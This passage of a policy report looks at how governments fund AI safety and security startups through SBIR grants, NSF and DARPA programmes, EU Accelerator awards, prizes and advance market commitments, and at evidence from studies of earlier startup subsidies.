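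Agencies with large SBIR budgets can now make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million. A company must have already received a Phase II award and must match the new money dollar for dollar, with new private capital or federal money from outside SBIR and STTR. Like Britain's matched funding, these awards suit a security product with paying customers better than a tool that mostly benefits people other than its buyers.

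### Awards to makers of AI security and testing tools

The Small Business Administration, which oversees the SBIR and STTR programmes, says they have awarded more than $81 billion since 1982 (*Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization*, 2026). Only a tiny part of this has gone to AI safety tools, but several toolmakers have won awards.

HiddenLayer (2023), a Texas startup that protects machine-learning models from attack, announced a $1.25 million SBIR contract from the US Air Force 19 months after its founding. The contract was "Direct to Phase II", an option for companies that can already show their idea is feasible. In April 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced a $1.8 million STTR award that included research with the University at Buffalo.

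The first contract paid HiddenLayer to apply its security platform to the Air Force's problems. The Air Force presumably got better protection for its AI, but the contract may not have added to the supply of safety tools, because HiddenLayer had already built the platform and private investors are keen on AI security.

The US Space Force awarded Jaxon a $1.54 million Phase III contract (Jaxon, 2025). Jaxon's system lets staff who watch for missile launches search satellite data in ordinary language, and it drafts reports for them. Jaxon also supplies guardrails to keep the language models within the Space Force's rules. The contract is only partly for a safety tool, since much of its value comes from making AI useful for a new task.

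The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used SBIR more directly. It asked small companies for proposals on "AI User Trust" and chose ObjectSecurity for a Phase I project. The company planned a proof of concept to help people understand and moderate the output of large language models. Many organisations could use such a tool, whereas Jaxon built its system for one military task.

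Other agencies could copy NIST without a new law or a new fund by inviting proposals on AI safety. If they devoted 1% of SBIR awards to it, startups would get about $44 million a year at 2022 spending levels. This would leave less for small companies in other fields.

### NSF's programme for safe AI systems

NSF also ran a programme specifically for AI safety with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars. A project could get up to $800,000 over three years. Larger projects could get up to $1.5 million over four years but had to test their methods on a real system.

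Startups could not apply, because NSF accepted applications only from universities and non-profit research organisations. It also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university could not improve its chances by offering to pay part of the project's costs. The programme excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which is much of the work that AI security companies do.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. Universities and their research institutes ran all of them. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods of machine learning, and only two clearly concerned generative AI. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

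Some of this research could lead to products. For example, a team at the University of Virginia planned to test existing self-driving software in rare but realistic situations and fix the failures. If the method works, a startup could sell it to carmakers. SBIR could help at that stage, since most companies in NSF's programme recently grew out of federally funded research.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

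In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published a plan for more federal research on AI assurance and security. Its author, Jam Kraprayoon, also co-wrote the Social Market Foundation's briefing on the British market. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argued that companies will fix faults that annoy their customers but are likely to neglect three areas of research:

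- **Unexpected abilities and behaviour.** Researchers need better ways to predict what larger AI systems will be able to do, and to test for dangers such as deception or help with weapons.
- **Hardware and infrastructure security.** This includes stopping hostile states from stealing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- **AI agents.** Agents may cause failures together that nobody would find by testing them separately.

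Fundamental research on AI behaviour is expensive and earns little at first. Protection against hostile states may take years to develop, and companies may not start without a clear sign that someone will buy it. When several agents cause harm together, it can be hard to tell who is legally responsible, so no company has a strong reason to prevent such harm.

Kraprayoon's main proposal was a research consortium led by NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. AI companies would provide computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to the results, the right to use them commercially, and help from government-funded researchers with the companies' own problems. The government could use the results for its own purposes.

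The plan also called for faster ways to pay for research. NSF already makes small, quick grants through two schemes, EAGER and RAPID, which Kraprayoon wanted it to use for AI assurance. An earlier NSF scheme of this kind reportedly led to "transformative" results in more than 10% of its projects. Agencies could also make more use of "other transactions", agreements that avoid many of the usual rules for federal contracts. The plan suggested advance market commitments for technologies with clear milestones.

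Finally, Kraprayoon proposed a fellowship programme costing about $40 million a year, including the grants its fellows would hand out. Some fellows would be PhD students and postdoctoral researchers working on AI security and reliability, and others would manage the quick grants for a fixed term. Agencies could start on a smaller scale without new money by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security.

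### How much of the proposal the government has adopted

The US government has since adopted something close to the consortium, though possibly for other reasons. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* promised a new national strategy for AI research. The plan also called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. DARPA (2026) cites this call as the basis for its new programme, AI Forge. In September 2025, a White House memo told agencies to prioritise similar subjects, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

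These priorities only partly match Kraprayoon's. Both include security, but AI Forge's three main themes don't include hardware security or interactions between agents, although individual projects may touch on them.

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge together, as Kraprayoon had suggested for the consortium. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum in which universities, companies and government bodies choose and manage research projects. Eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026 to help identify the most important problems. The resulting report sets out 15 research challenges, which NSF says the programme will revisit every six months.

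AI Forge should also be faster than an ordinary research programme. A university submits a five-page abstract, and the best teams present their ideas at a pitch day. Each project lasts up to a year, and new calls should open about every six months. DARPA originally expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the application website, gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first cycle, plus computing costs.

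Only American universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects. A startup can join as a partner if the non-profit that runs the programme approves it. Project teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use it, even in commercial products. This could help a startup that wants to turn the research into software, but its competitors could use the same code. AI Forge's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

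AI Forge does not include Kraprayoon's fellowship, small quick grants or advance market commitments. Another DARPA programme, CLARA, supports research on combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning to make AI more dependable. It pays teams as they reach milestones such as demonstrations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

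### Grants and equity from the European Union

The European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds new technology for the European Union, offers much larger sums to individual startups than most British grants did. Its Accelerator programme gives a company a grant of up to €2.5 million, covering up to 70% of a project's costs. It can also buy shares in the company, a combination the EIC calls "blended finance". The average investment is €3.72 million, according to the EIC's *61 start-ups and SMEs secure EIC support* (2026).

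If a startup's project costs €3.5 million, the grant would cover at most €2.45 million, and the company would have to find the other €1.05 million. Selling shares to the EIC could help with this and with later costs, such as sales staff, but the investment may arrive too late to pay the first salaries. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports that the EIC expected to sign most grant agreements within three months of its June 2026 decisions, with investments to follow.

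Competition for EIC funding is intense. In the first round of 2024, the EIC chose 68 of the 969 companies that submitted full proposals, or 7%. Agence Europe's *Sixty-eight highly innovative companies to share €411 million in European funding* (2024) put their funding at about €165 million in grants and €245 million in equity. In June 2026, the EIC chose 38 companies. Another 95 applications met its standard but got no money, and those applicants received a Seal of Excellence, which may help them find funding elsewhere.

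At least three companies that test or monitor AI have been successful:

- **Giskard**, in France, makes software that tests AI systems for faults and helps to correct them. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its project under blended finance.
- **QuantPi**, in Germany, proposed a platform to check generative AI for safety and fairness and to monitor it continuously. The European Innovation Council (2023) selected it for a grant without an investment.
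- **NannyML**, in Belgium, proposed a project on reducing uncertainty in AI. The European Innovation Council (2025) selected it for blended finance.

Giskard planned to use the money to improve its product and extend it to computer vision and time series (data recorded over time, such as daily sales). It also hoped to help customers prepare for the EU's AI Act. These plans seem more likely to produce a usable tool than most of the British projects described earlier, because Giskard already had a product. However, the EU's records describe what these companies planned when the EU selected them, so they don't show whether the money led to more sales or better tools.

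The table compares the main American and European programmes. The SBIR and STTR award sizes and cost share are for NSF.

| Programme | Budget | Award size | Share of costs paid | Can startups apply? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR and STTR | About $5.1 billion in 2022, for all technologies | Up to $305,000 in Phase I and $1.25 million in Phase II | Direct costs, overheads and a fee | Yes | HiddenLayer won $1.25 million and $1.8 million from the Air Force |
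| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned over two years | Up to $1.5 million | No voluntary cost sharing allowed | No | 11 university projects in the first round |
| AI Forge | Several awards expected in each cycle | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle | Labour and overheads, with separate help for computing | Only as partners | No active projects listed |
| EIC Accelerator | About €411 million in the first round of 2024, for all technologies | Grant of up to €2.5 million, plus an average investment of €3.72 million | Up to 70% from the grant | Yes | Selected Giskard, QuantPi and NannyML |

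### Canada and South Korea

Canada supports some safety research through Britain's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute names the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, among the project's first partners. This saves Canada the cost of running its own competition, and Canadian developers can use any published results. But Canadian money may go to startups in other countries.

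Canada also has a general grant programme, the Industrial Research Assistance Program, which gives small and medium-sized Canadian businesses technical advice and pays part of their research costs. A company that makes AI safety tools can apply, but it competes with companies in every other field.

Some Asian governments also fund startups directly. In South Korea's Tech Incubator Program for Startups (TIPS), approved private investors choose a startup and invest their own money, and the government then adds a research grant. Singapore has instead set up a pilot that matches testing companies with organisations that use AI.

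Under the Korean method, officials don't have to judge each business plan by themselves, and investors have a reason to choose carefully because they can lose their own money. This might work well for an AI firewall. But, like matched funding, it favours tools that will earn money, and the government could not fund a tool that investors had turned down.

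## What studies of earlier startup subsidies found

Few governments, if any, have tested whether a grant for AI safety work changed what a startup did. The best evidence comes from older programmes that paid small companies to develop energy, military and other technology. The programmes' results differ, but the more careful studies give some idea of which grants make a difference.

### How to tell whether a grant mattered

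To measure a subsidy's additionality, an evaluator has to estimate how the funded startups would have done without it. The number of startups that later raised money or sold a product is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of additionality because officials try to pick good companies, and good companies often succeed without help.

The cheapest way to find out whether companies needed a subsidy is to ask them. The economist Scott Wallsten argued in *The R&D Boondoggle* that a company hoping for another grant is unlikely to admit that it didn't need the last one. He criticised official reviews of the American SBIR programme for surveying only the winners. One supporter in Congress boasted that about a quarter of SBIR projects led to a new product on the market. Wallsten replied that such a high rate might mean officials were choosing safe projects that companies would have funded without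 a grant.

Evaluators can also compare winners with similar companies that received nothing. But it is much easier to match companies by size and age than by the quality of their ideas.

A better method, regression discontinuity, compares companies just above and just below the funding cutoff. Suppose that officials rank ten applicants and can afford two grants. The second and third companies are probably about equally good, but only the second gets money. Any later difference between those two could be luck, but luck mostly evens out over hundreds of competitions, so the average difference shows the effect of the grant. The method fails if officials can move a favoured applicant above the cutoff, and its results apply most directly to applicants near it.

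### Why two early studies disagreed

David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies on whether public research funding adds to private spending or crowds it out, and found no clear answer. Two well-known studies of SBIR from about the same time reached opposite conclusions.

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared SBIR winners with matched companies over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions that already had a lot of it. Winning several awards brought no further improvement.

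One possible explanation is certification. In *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, Lerner and Kegler write that investors struggle to judge new technology companies, so a government award could reassure them that a company is a good one.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to separate the effect of the awards from the quality of the companies. He studied 513 companies involved in SBIR's second phase between 1990 and 1992. He used differences in the SBIR budgets of the agencies each company could apply to, since a larger budget means more awards but doesn't make a company more innovative. Awards had no effect on employment. Each one reduced a company's own research spending by about $530,000, slightly more than the award itself, which suggests that the awards completely crowded out private spending.

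The crowding-out estimate is very uncertain. It used only 81 observations, and the published statistics imply a 95% range from about $75,000 to almost $1 million. All 81 came from companies listed on a stock exchange, because other companies don't have to publish their research spending. A listed company can cut its research budget when it receives a grant, but a new startup may have no budget to cut. In addition, 61 of the 513 companies had each received more than ten awards in three years. The result is therefore a better guide to established contractors than to a startup with its first product.

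### Small and large grants for energy startups

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied SBIR grants by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. The grants came from two US Department of Energy offices that deal with renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels. Brown and Howell (2018), in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes*, give the sample as 5,021 applications from 4,545 companies, in 428 first-phase competitions between 1995 and 2013. Competitions averaged 10.6 applicants and 1.7 winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would get money, because a separate office decided that.

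First-phase winners received up to $150,000 for about nine months of early testing. They could then apply for a second-phase grant of up to $1 million over two years. The venture capital figures below come from an earlier version of the study, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, and from Brown and Howell. The rest come from Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*.

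| Outcome | Effect of a first-phase grant | Effect of a second-phase grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | Rose from 10% to 19% | None found |
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled |
| Employees | Up 19% | None found |
| Total pay | Up 29% | None found |
| Revenue | Up 15% | None found |

Of every 100 companies that won first-phase grants, 19 raised venture capital, but about 10 of them would have raised it without the grant, so counting all 19 as successes would overstate the grants' effect. For each additional venture-backed company, the government paid for about 11 grants, or up to $1.7 million.

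The second-phase grants were almost seven times as large but seem to have achieved much less. In 2012, the department spent $38 million on 257 first-phase grants and $112 million on 111 second-phase grants. Brown and Howell estimate that moving all the second-phase money to the first phase would have paid for 750 more small grants and multiplied the programme's effect on patents by 2.5.

Second-phase competitions had too few applicants for Howell to use the funding line, so she compared all winners with all losers, which should have made the grants look better than they were. But the programme also kept some strong companies away by excluding those that had changed their business strategy or sold more than half their shares to investors. According to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an article by Howell for the National Bureau of Economic Research, almost 40% of first-phase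 winners never applied for the second phase, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. A large grant with more flexible rules might do better, so these results do not prove that large grants are a bad idea.

Howell also tested the certification theory and found that the officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed once she accounted for who had won a grant. They should have if awards gave investors useful information about a company's quality. She argues instead that the money paid for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked. For example, Oscilla Power, a Seattle startup that makes wave-power equipment, won a first-phase grant in May 2011. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive said the grant-funded work had helped.

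The grants made the most difference to young companies and to those with few or no patents. Each SBIR award a company had already won reduced the effect on patents by 20%. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* lists hydropower, carbon capture and efficient buildings among the technologies that benefited most, while grants for coal and natural gas had no measurable effect. These results are encouraging for a safety fund because clean energy, like AI safety, has large benefits for people who don't pay for it.

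### Should the government choose the topic?

The US Air Force used to offer SBIR awards only for very specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared open and conventional calls. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied for first-phase awards between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the cutoff for funding. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, while a conventional one paid $150,000 for nine months.

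Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later defence contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, its chance of venture capital by about 12 points, and its chance of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to increase the chance of winning more SBIR awards, so they may have encouraged companies to rely on grants. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the difference between open and conventional awards remained in many further checks.

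Open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, but this does not seem to explain the calls' success. Howell and colleagues also looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional call before applying to an open one. For these companies, an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, though its effect on venture capital was less clear. Within the conventional programme, awards for broader topics led to more patents than awards for narrow ones.

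The best-known winner of an open award is Anduril, a military technology company that received its first government contract this way in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in defence contracts. This alone is little evidence of the programme's effect, because Anduril already had venture capital and might have won those contracts without the award.

There is also a good argument for narrower calls. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) say that SBIR is most useful when an agency knows of a technology that would benefit the public but earn little for its inventor, such as a wearable sensor for monitoring patients in clinical trials. They want evaluators to ask what companies invented with the money, as well as how they performed.

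Many AI safety tools fit this description. A fund could specify a problem, such as detecting AI agents that hide what they are doing, and let applicants choose the method. A completely open call might mostly attract products with obvious customers, and a call for one technique might miss a better one.

### Evidence from other countries

Santoleri and co-authors studied the SME Instrument, a European Union programme for small companies that the EIC Accelerator later replaced, by comparing applicants on either side of the funding cutoff. Howell and colleagues report that the programme had strong positive effects on investment and patenting. As in the American energy study, these effects seem to have come from the money rather than the prestige of winning, since companies that received a quality label but no grant did not improve. The EIC's Seal of Excellence may therefore be a poor substitute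 for a grant.

Not every study found benefits. Santoleri and co-authors' *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a presentation of the European work, mentions an Italian study that also used a funding line and found no effect. Copying the American programme does not guarantee the same results. Inoue and Yamaguchi's *Evaluation of the Small Business Innovation Research Program in Japan* compared winners in Japan's version of SBIR with matched companies and found no advantage in sales, employment or patents.

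Britain has a similar scheme, the Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), through which public bodies pay companies to develop solutions to problems the bodies face. UKRI's *Evaluation of the SBRI* (2022) could not determine whether the awards had any effect, because winners and unsuccessful applicants differed too much in size for a fair comparison and too few winners appeared in official data on research spending.

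### Online child protection tools

The Safety Tech Challenge Fund is a closer precedent for an AI safety fund, because it paid British companies to build tools that protect people other than the buyer. In the first round, five companies received £85,000 each to build prototypes over five months, according to *Safety Tech Challenge Fund*, a page by DCMS, the department that ran the fund. The prototypes were meant to detect child sexual abuse images on services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. Extra money for additional features brought the total to about £555,000.

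The government asked REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online privacy and harm, to test the tools independently. As far as the centre knew, this was the first public evaluation of its kind, according to its *Safety Tech Challenge Fund Update*. The researchers checked each prototype against a set of criteria and gave advice where it fell short. None of the tools weakened the encryption itself. However, the University of Bristol reported that the researchers had concluded nobody could guarantee that users' messages would stay confidential if software monitored everything before encrypting it.

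The Home Secretary nevertheless cited the programme as evidence that detection was technically feasible. *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), a post on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, praised the researchers but called the challenge "intellectually dishonest", because encryption is supposed to stop outsiders from learning anything about a message. A tool that does its job can therefore still be harmful, including an AI safety tool that works by reading people's conversations with a chatbot.

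The second round began in February 2023 and dealt with links to abuse material. Three companies received up to £120,000 each, so grants made up at most about half of the round's £700,000 cost. DSIT had money for up to five projects, but only three met the required standard.

The consultancy PUBLIC evaluated the second round for DSIT. Its *Evaluation of Safety Tech Challenge Fund Round 2* (2024) found that all three companies had built working prototypes after nine months, but none had a product on sale. CameraForensics had arranged a trial with a law enforcement body. Vistalworks looked for government users but found none, so it tested its tool with private companies. The Centre for Factories of the Future was still discussing a test with the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps a list of known abuse links.

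All three companies said they would have done less of the work, or none of it, without the grant. This is plausible, because few customers were asking for such tools and all three companies had to move into the field from other work. But Wallsten warned about this kind of answer. PUBLIC had no comparison group and began work in the final quarter of the projects. The recipients said that taking part had brought no new interest from investors, which PUBLIC didn't count as a failure because the fund had not aimed to attract them.

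The recipients' practical complaints are probably more reliable. Some had expected government bodies to supply data or test their products, and discovered too late that they wouldn't. An AI safety fund could have the same problem if it doesn't tell startups in advance which models they can test and who will try out their tools. Innovate UK also paid the grants quarterly in arrears, and staff at one company had to defer their salaries.

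The two rounds cost less than £1.3 million in total, which is too little to explain much growth in the online safety sector. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, during the second round. The Act gives platforms a legal reason to look for illegal material, so later sales of tools that find it may be due more to the law than to the grants.

### Support for cyber security startups

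Britain has also spent public money on cyber security startups, much of it on accelerators and innovation centres rather than large grants. In 2018, the government put £13.5 million into LORCA, an innovation centre in London. Such centres advise startups and introduce them to large customers, which can help a company that already has a product.

The British cyber security sector has since grown, but companies had other reasons to spend more on security. Attacks became more expensive, and since 2018 European data protection law has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales. Accelerators also choose promising startups, so the money those startups later raise is a poor measure of what the support achieved.

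### What applies to AI safety tools

The evidence is strongest for small, early grants to young companies that have not won an award before. In both the energy and Air Force programmes, awards to larger companies that won often seem to have crowded out private investment. A safety fund could therefore make many first awards and limit repeat ones.

AI safety tools differ from energy technology in that most are software. Brown and Howell report that first-phase grants did more to attract venture capital for hardware companies than for software companies. A wave-power startup can't show investors much without building an expensive machine, whereas a founder may be able to build a first version of a testing tool in a few weeks, especially if AI agents write the code. Grants may therefore make more difference to tools that need a lot of computing power or specialised staff.

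The energy grants also seem to have worked mainly by helping companies prove themselves to investors. That helps a startup whose tool will sell once it works. But investors may reject a tool for detecting deception in frontier models even after a successful test, because it has so few possible customers. Venture capital could then increase least for the startups with the strongest case for a subsidy.

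Patents are not a good measure of wider benefits either. In the 2014 version of her study, Howell found no effect on how often others cited the winners' patents, and took this as a sign that little knowledge had spread to other companies. But a safety startup that publishes its method instead of patenting it might help far more people, and it would have no patent on that method for others to cite.

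The choice of measure also affects which projects officials pick. Wallsten describes a 1992 review in which government reviewers noted the Defense Department's low rate of commercial success with SBIR and asked whether the department should emphasize sales more. He points out that a manager could get a better review next time by funding less risky projects. If a government judges a safety fund by the venture capital its startups raise, the fund will probably pay for AI firewalls that investors would have backed anyway.

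### How a safety-tool fund could evaluate itself

A fund could avoid many of these problems by planning its evaluation before it opens. Suppose it has £10 million, sets aside £500,000 for evaluation, and has enough left for 95 grants of £100,000. If it receives 300 applications, it could score them, fund the best 55, reject the weakest 165, and award the remaining 40 grants by lottery among the 80 applicants in the middle. Later differences between the lottery's 40 winners and 40 losers would be due to the grants or to chance.

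Wallsten supported a similar idea from the economist Adam Jaffe, though he expected politicians to resist it. A lottery might not make the fund's choices much worse, since officials in Howell's study could not predict which applicants would do best. If ministers refused a lottery, the fund could still compare companies that scored just above and just below the cutoff for funding. In that case, the people scoring the applications shouldn't know the cutoff in advance.

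The fund would have to choose carefully which outcomes to measure because the groups are small. It would need about 240 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19% in the share that raise venture funding. Forty in each would be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 55% in the share of startups whose tool an outside organisation was using two years later. At those rates, the fund would have paid about £333,000 for each additional tool in use. Repeating the same lottery over several rounds would allow the fund to detect smaller effects.

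Applicants should agree when they apply to answer a short survey every year, whether or not they win. The fund should record their company numbers, so that evaluators can find them in official data, and should keep all application scores. The Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of evaluation data, which limited what Howell and colleagues could study.

Use is still not the same as reduced harm. An independent laboratory could test the tools on faults that their makers have not seen, and compare the results with those of free alternatives. Suitable measures would depend on the product:

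| Tool | Possible measure of reduced harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI firewall | Share of new attacks it stops, and share of harmless messages it blocks by mistake | Attackers will adapt to it |
| Monitoring tool for medical AI | Diagnostic errors in hospitals that get the tool first, compared with hospitals that wait | Hospitals must look for errors equally carefully |
| Bias audit | Change in unfair decisions after the audit | The customer may fix only what the auditor measured |
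| Interpretability tool | Share of deliberately hidden faults that researchers find with and without the tool | Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones |

For the hospital comparison, the fund could choose at random which hospitals go first. It should not rely on the number of incidents customers report. A good monitoring tool will find problems that nobody noticed before, so reported incidents may rise even as patients become safer. Very rare disasters may produce no incidents to count, and laboratory tests would have to be enough. Evaluators should also look for new harms, as REPHRAIN did with privacy.

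Even a well-run lottery can mismeasure the value of grants if they also affect the losers. If a losing startup uses code that a winner published, both groups improve and the comparison understates the grant's value. If a winner takes customers from a loser, the comparison overstates it. The annual survey could check for both effects by asking startups which published tools they use and which competitors they have lost sales to.

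## Paying for results: prizes, milestone payments and purchase commitments

A government that gives a startup a grant has usually spent much of the money before anyone knows whether the tool works. With pull funding, the government names a result and pays only when someone achieves it. Officials don't have to guess which applicant will succeed, but they do have to describe the result precisely enough to test for it. The startup also has to find another way to pay its staff until it achieves the result.

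### How the money moves

The sponsor of a prize announces a target, a sum of money and a deadline, and anyone who meets the entry rules can compete. Entrants pay for their own work. Judges test the entries, and the sponsor pays either the first team to reach the target or the best team at the deadline. The losers get nothing, however close they came. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' film ratings 10% more accurate. Two teams finished with the same score in 2009, and the whole prize went to the one that had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

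Milestone payments go to a startup that the government has already chosen. The contract divides the work into stages and sets a fixed price for completing each one. A startup that makes a monitoring tool for medical AI might get £200,000 for a working prototype, £300,000 once an independent laboratory confirms that the tool catches enough faults, and £400,000 after a hospital has used it for six months. If the tool fails the laboratory's test, the startup keeps the first payment but loses whatever it spent on the second stage.

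An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a product that does not yet exist. The government writes a specification and signs the commitment. Startups develop products at their own expense, and an independent body tests them. If customers choose to buy a product that has passed, the government pays the seller a fixed amount on top of the price of each sale, up to a limit. In return, the seller usually agrees to keep charging customers a low price after the subsidy runs out.

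These forms divide the risk differently:

| Form of support | When the government pays | If the tool fails its test | If the tool works but nobody buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | During the work | The government loses what it has paid | The government has still paid |
| Milestone payments | When the chosen startup completes each stage | The startup loses the cost of the current stage, and the government has paid for earlier ones | The government has paid for every stage except those that require a customer |
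| Prize | When a winner passes the test | The startup bears all its costs | The government has still paid the winner |
| Advance market commitment (price top-up) | When customers buy a tool that has passed | The startup bears all its costs | The startup bears all its costs |

### A worked example

Suppose a startup wants to build a tool that detects when AI agents hide what they are doing, and companies would pay £10,000 for a licence. The government promises to pay the startup another £40,000 for each of the first 100 licences it sells, if the tool passes a test. If the tool passes and the startup sells all 100, it receives £5 million: £1 million from customers and £4 million from the government, which is the most the government would have to pay.

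Say the startup has a 30% chance of passing and selling all 100 licences, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is £1.5 million, so it will invest only if its costs are lower than that. Without the commitment, its expected revenue would be only £0.3 million. The government's expected payment is £1.2 million, but it has to keep £4 million available.

If a second startup competes with the same chance of success, and the two share the sales when both succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% to 51%. The public benefits, but each startup's expected revenue falls to about £1.28 million. With ten startups, at least one is almost certain to succeed, but each expects less than £0.5 million. A startup that would have to spend £1 million might therefore stay out if it expects too many competitors.

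Delay also reduces the value of the promise. Suppose the startup must spend its money now, the sales arrive in three years, and investors want an average return of 20% a year. The expected £1.5 million is worth about £870,000 to them today. They would put in £1.5 million only if total sales were expected to reach about £8.6 million instead of £5 million. Governments can usually borrow much more cheaply than startups can raise money, so paying late is an expensive way to support a startup.

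The top-up also creates an opportunity for fraud. A startup could secretly refund a friendly company's £10,000 and still keep £40,000 of public money. The government would have to check that buyers are independent and use the tool.

If the tool passes but only 20 companies want it, the government pays £0.8 million and the startup receives £1 million. This protects taxpayers from paying for a product with no users. But it also makes the design unsuitable for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because there may not be 20 frontier developers in the world to buy it. A prize, or a government promise to buy the test, would suit that tool better.

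### What earlier prizes and commitments achieved

The best-known advance market commitment supported vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers promised to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return the donors added another $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses that each manufacturer agreed to supply. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified, more than 150 million children had received them, and they had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

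Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, perhaps several years later. The commitment also did little to encourage companies to invent new vaccines. Two of the three were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so the money mainly gave companies a reason to build factories. A software company doesn't need a factory, since an extra copy of its product costs almost nothing. The closest equivalent for safety tools would be a commitment that gets hospitals or banks to adopt a nearly finished tool. There is much less evidence that such a commitment can produce a tool that nobody yet knows how to build.

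Manufacturers also had good reason to expect payment, because the donors signed binding agreements and the World Bank guaranteed the money. A British startup would want similar assurance, because otherwise the next minister could cancel a predecessor's promise to buy software in 2029.

Prizes for space travel have attracted a lot of private money. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways give the example of NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which paid out $2 million and led to $20 million of investment in total. The earlier Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. But comparing the prize with the total spent counts the losers' spending as a benefit. If ten teams each spend £2 million on much the same tool, society has spent £20 million on one product, plus anything useful the losers learned.

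The Google Lunar XPRIZE shows that a prize can go unclaimed when the target is too hard. It offered $30 million in total, most of it for the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. Teams raised more than $300 million, but the contest ended in 2018 before any of them had launched, so Google kept most of its money. The teams received $5.25 million in milestone prizes for testing parts such as landing systems and cameras. Some carried on after the deadline, including SpaceIL, whose craft reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed.

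DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) is much closer to AI safety tools. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in ordinary software. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find, and they took points off teams that submitted many wrong answers. In the final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, which is better evidence that the systems would work outside the contest.

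DARPA paid out $29.5 million, but only $8.5 million of that depended on the final. It gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start, and seven semi-finalists $2 million each a year later. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won a total of $6 million across all three stages. The finalists also had to release their systems as open-source software, so anyone could use them.

### The British plan of 2024 and what came of it

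The most detailed proposal to use pull funding for AI safety tools in Britain is the July 2024 briefing by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. They thought startups faced three obstacles: uncertainty about future rules, uncertainty about which tools customers would need, and the risk of paying for research before there was much demand. They proposed combining push funding, pull funding and regulation.

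The push funding would be £10 million of seed grants from AISI's budget. A group of officials from AISI, DSIT's AI policy staff and the business department would choose the priorities.

The pull funding was much larger. DSIT would first study which method suited which technology, then put an initial £50 million into prizes, milestone payments and similar schemes. A team of AI specialists, economists and contract experts would run them. If private donors added £25 million, the fund would reach £75 million. DSIT would decide whether to spend more after seeing the first results.

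Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggested a £10 million prize for privacy-preserving audits. An auditor who wants to know what data a company used to train a model normally has to see the data, which the company may refuse to share because it is confidential. With the right cryptography, the company could prove a fact about the data or the model, such as that the training data contained no medical records, without revealing either.

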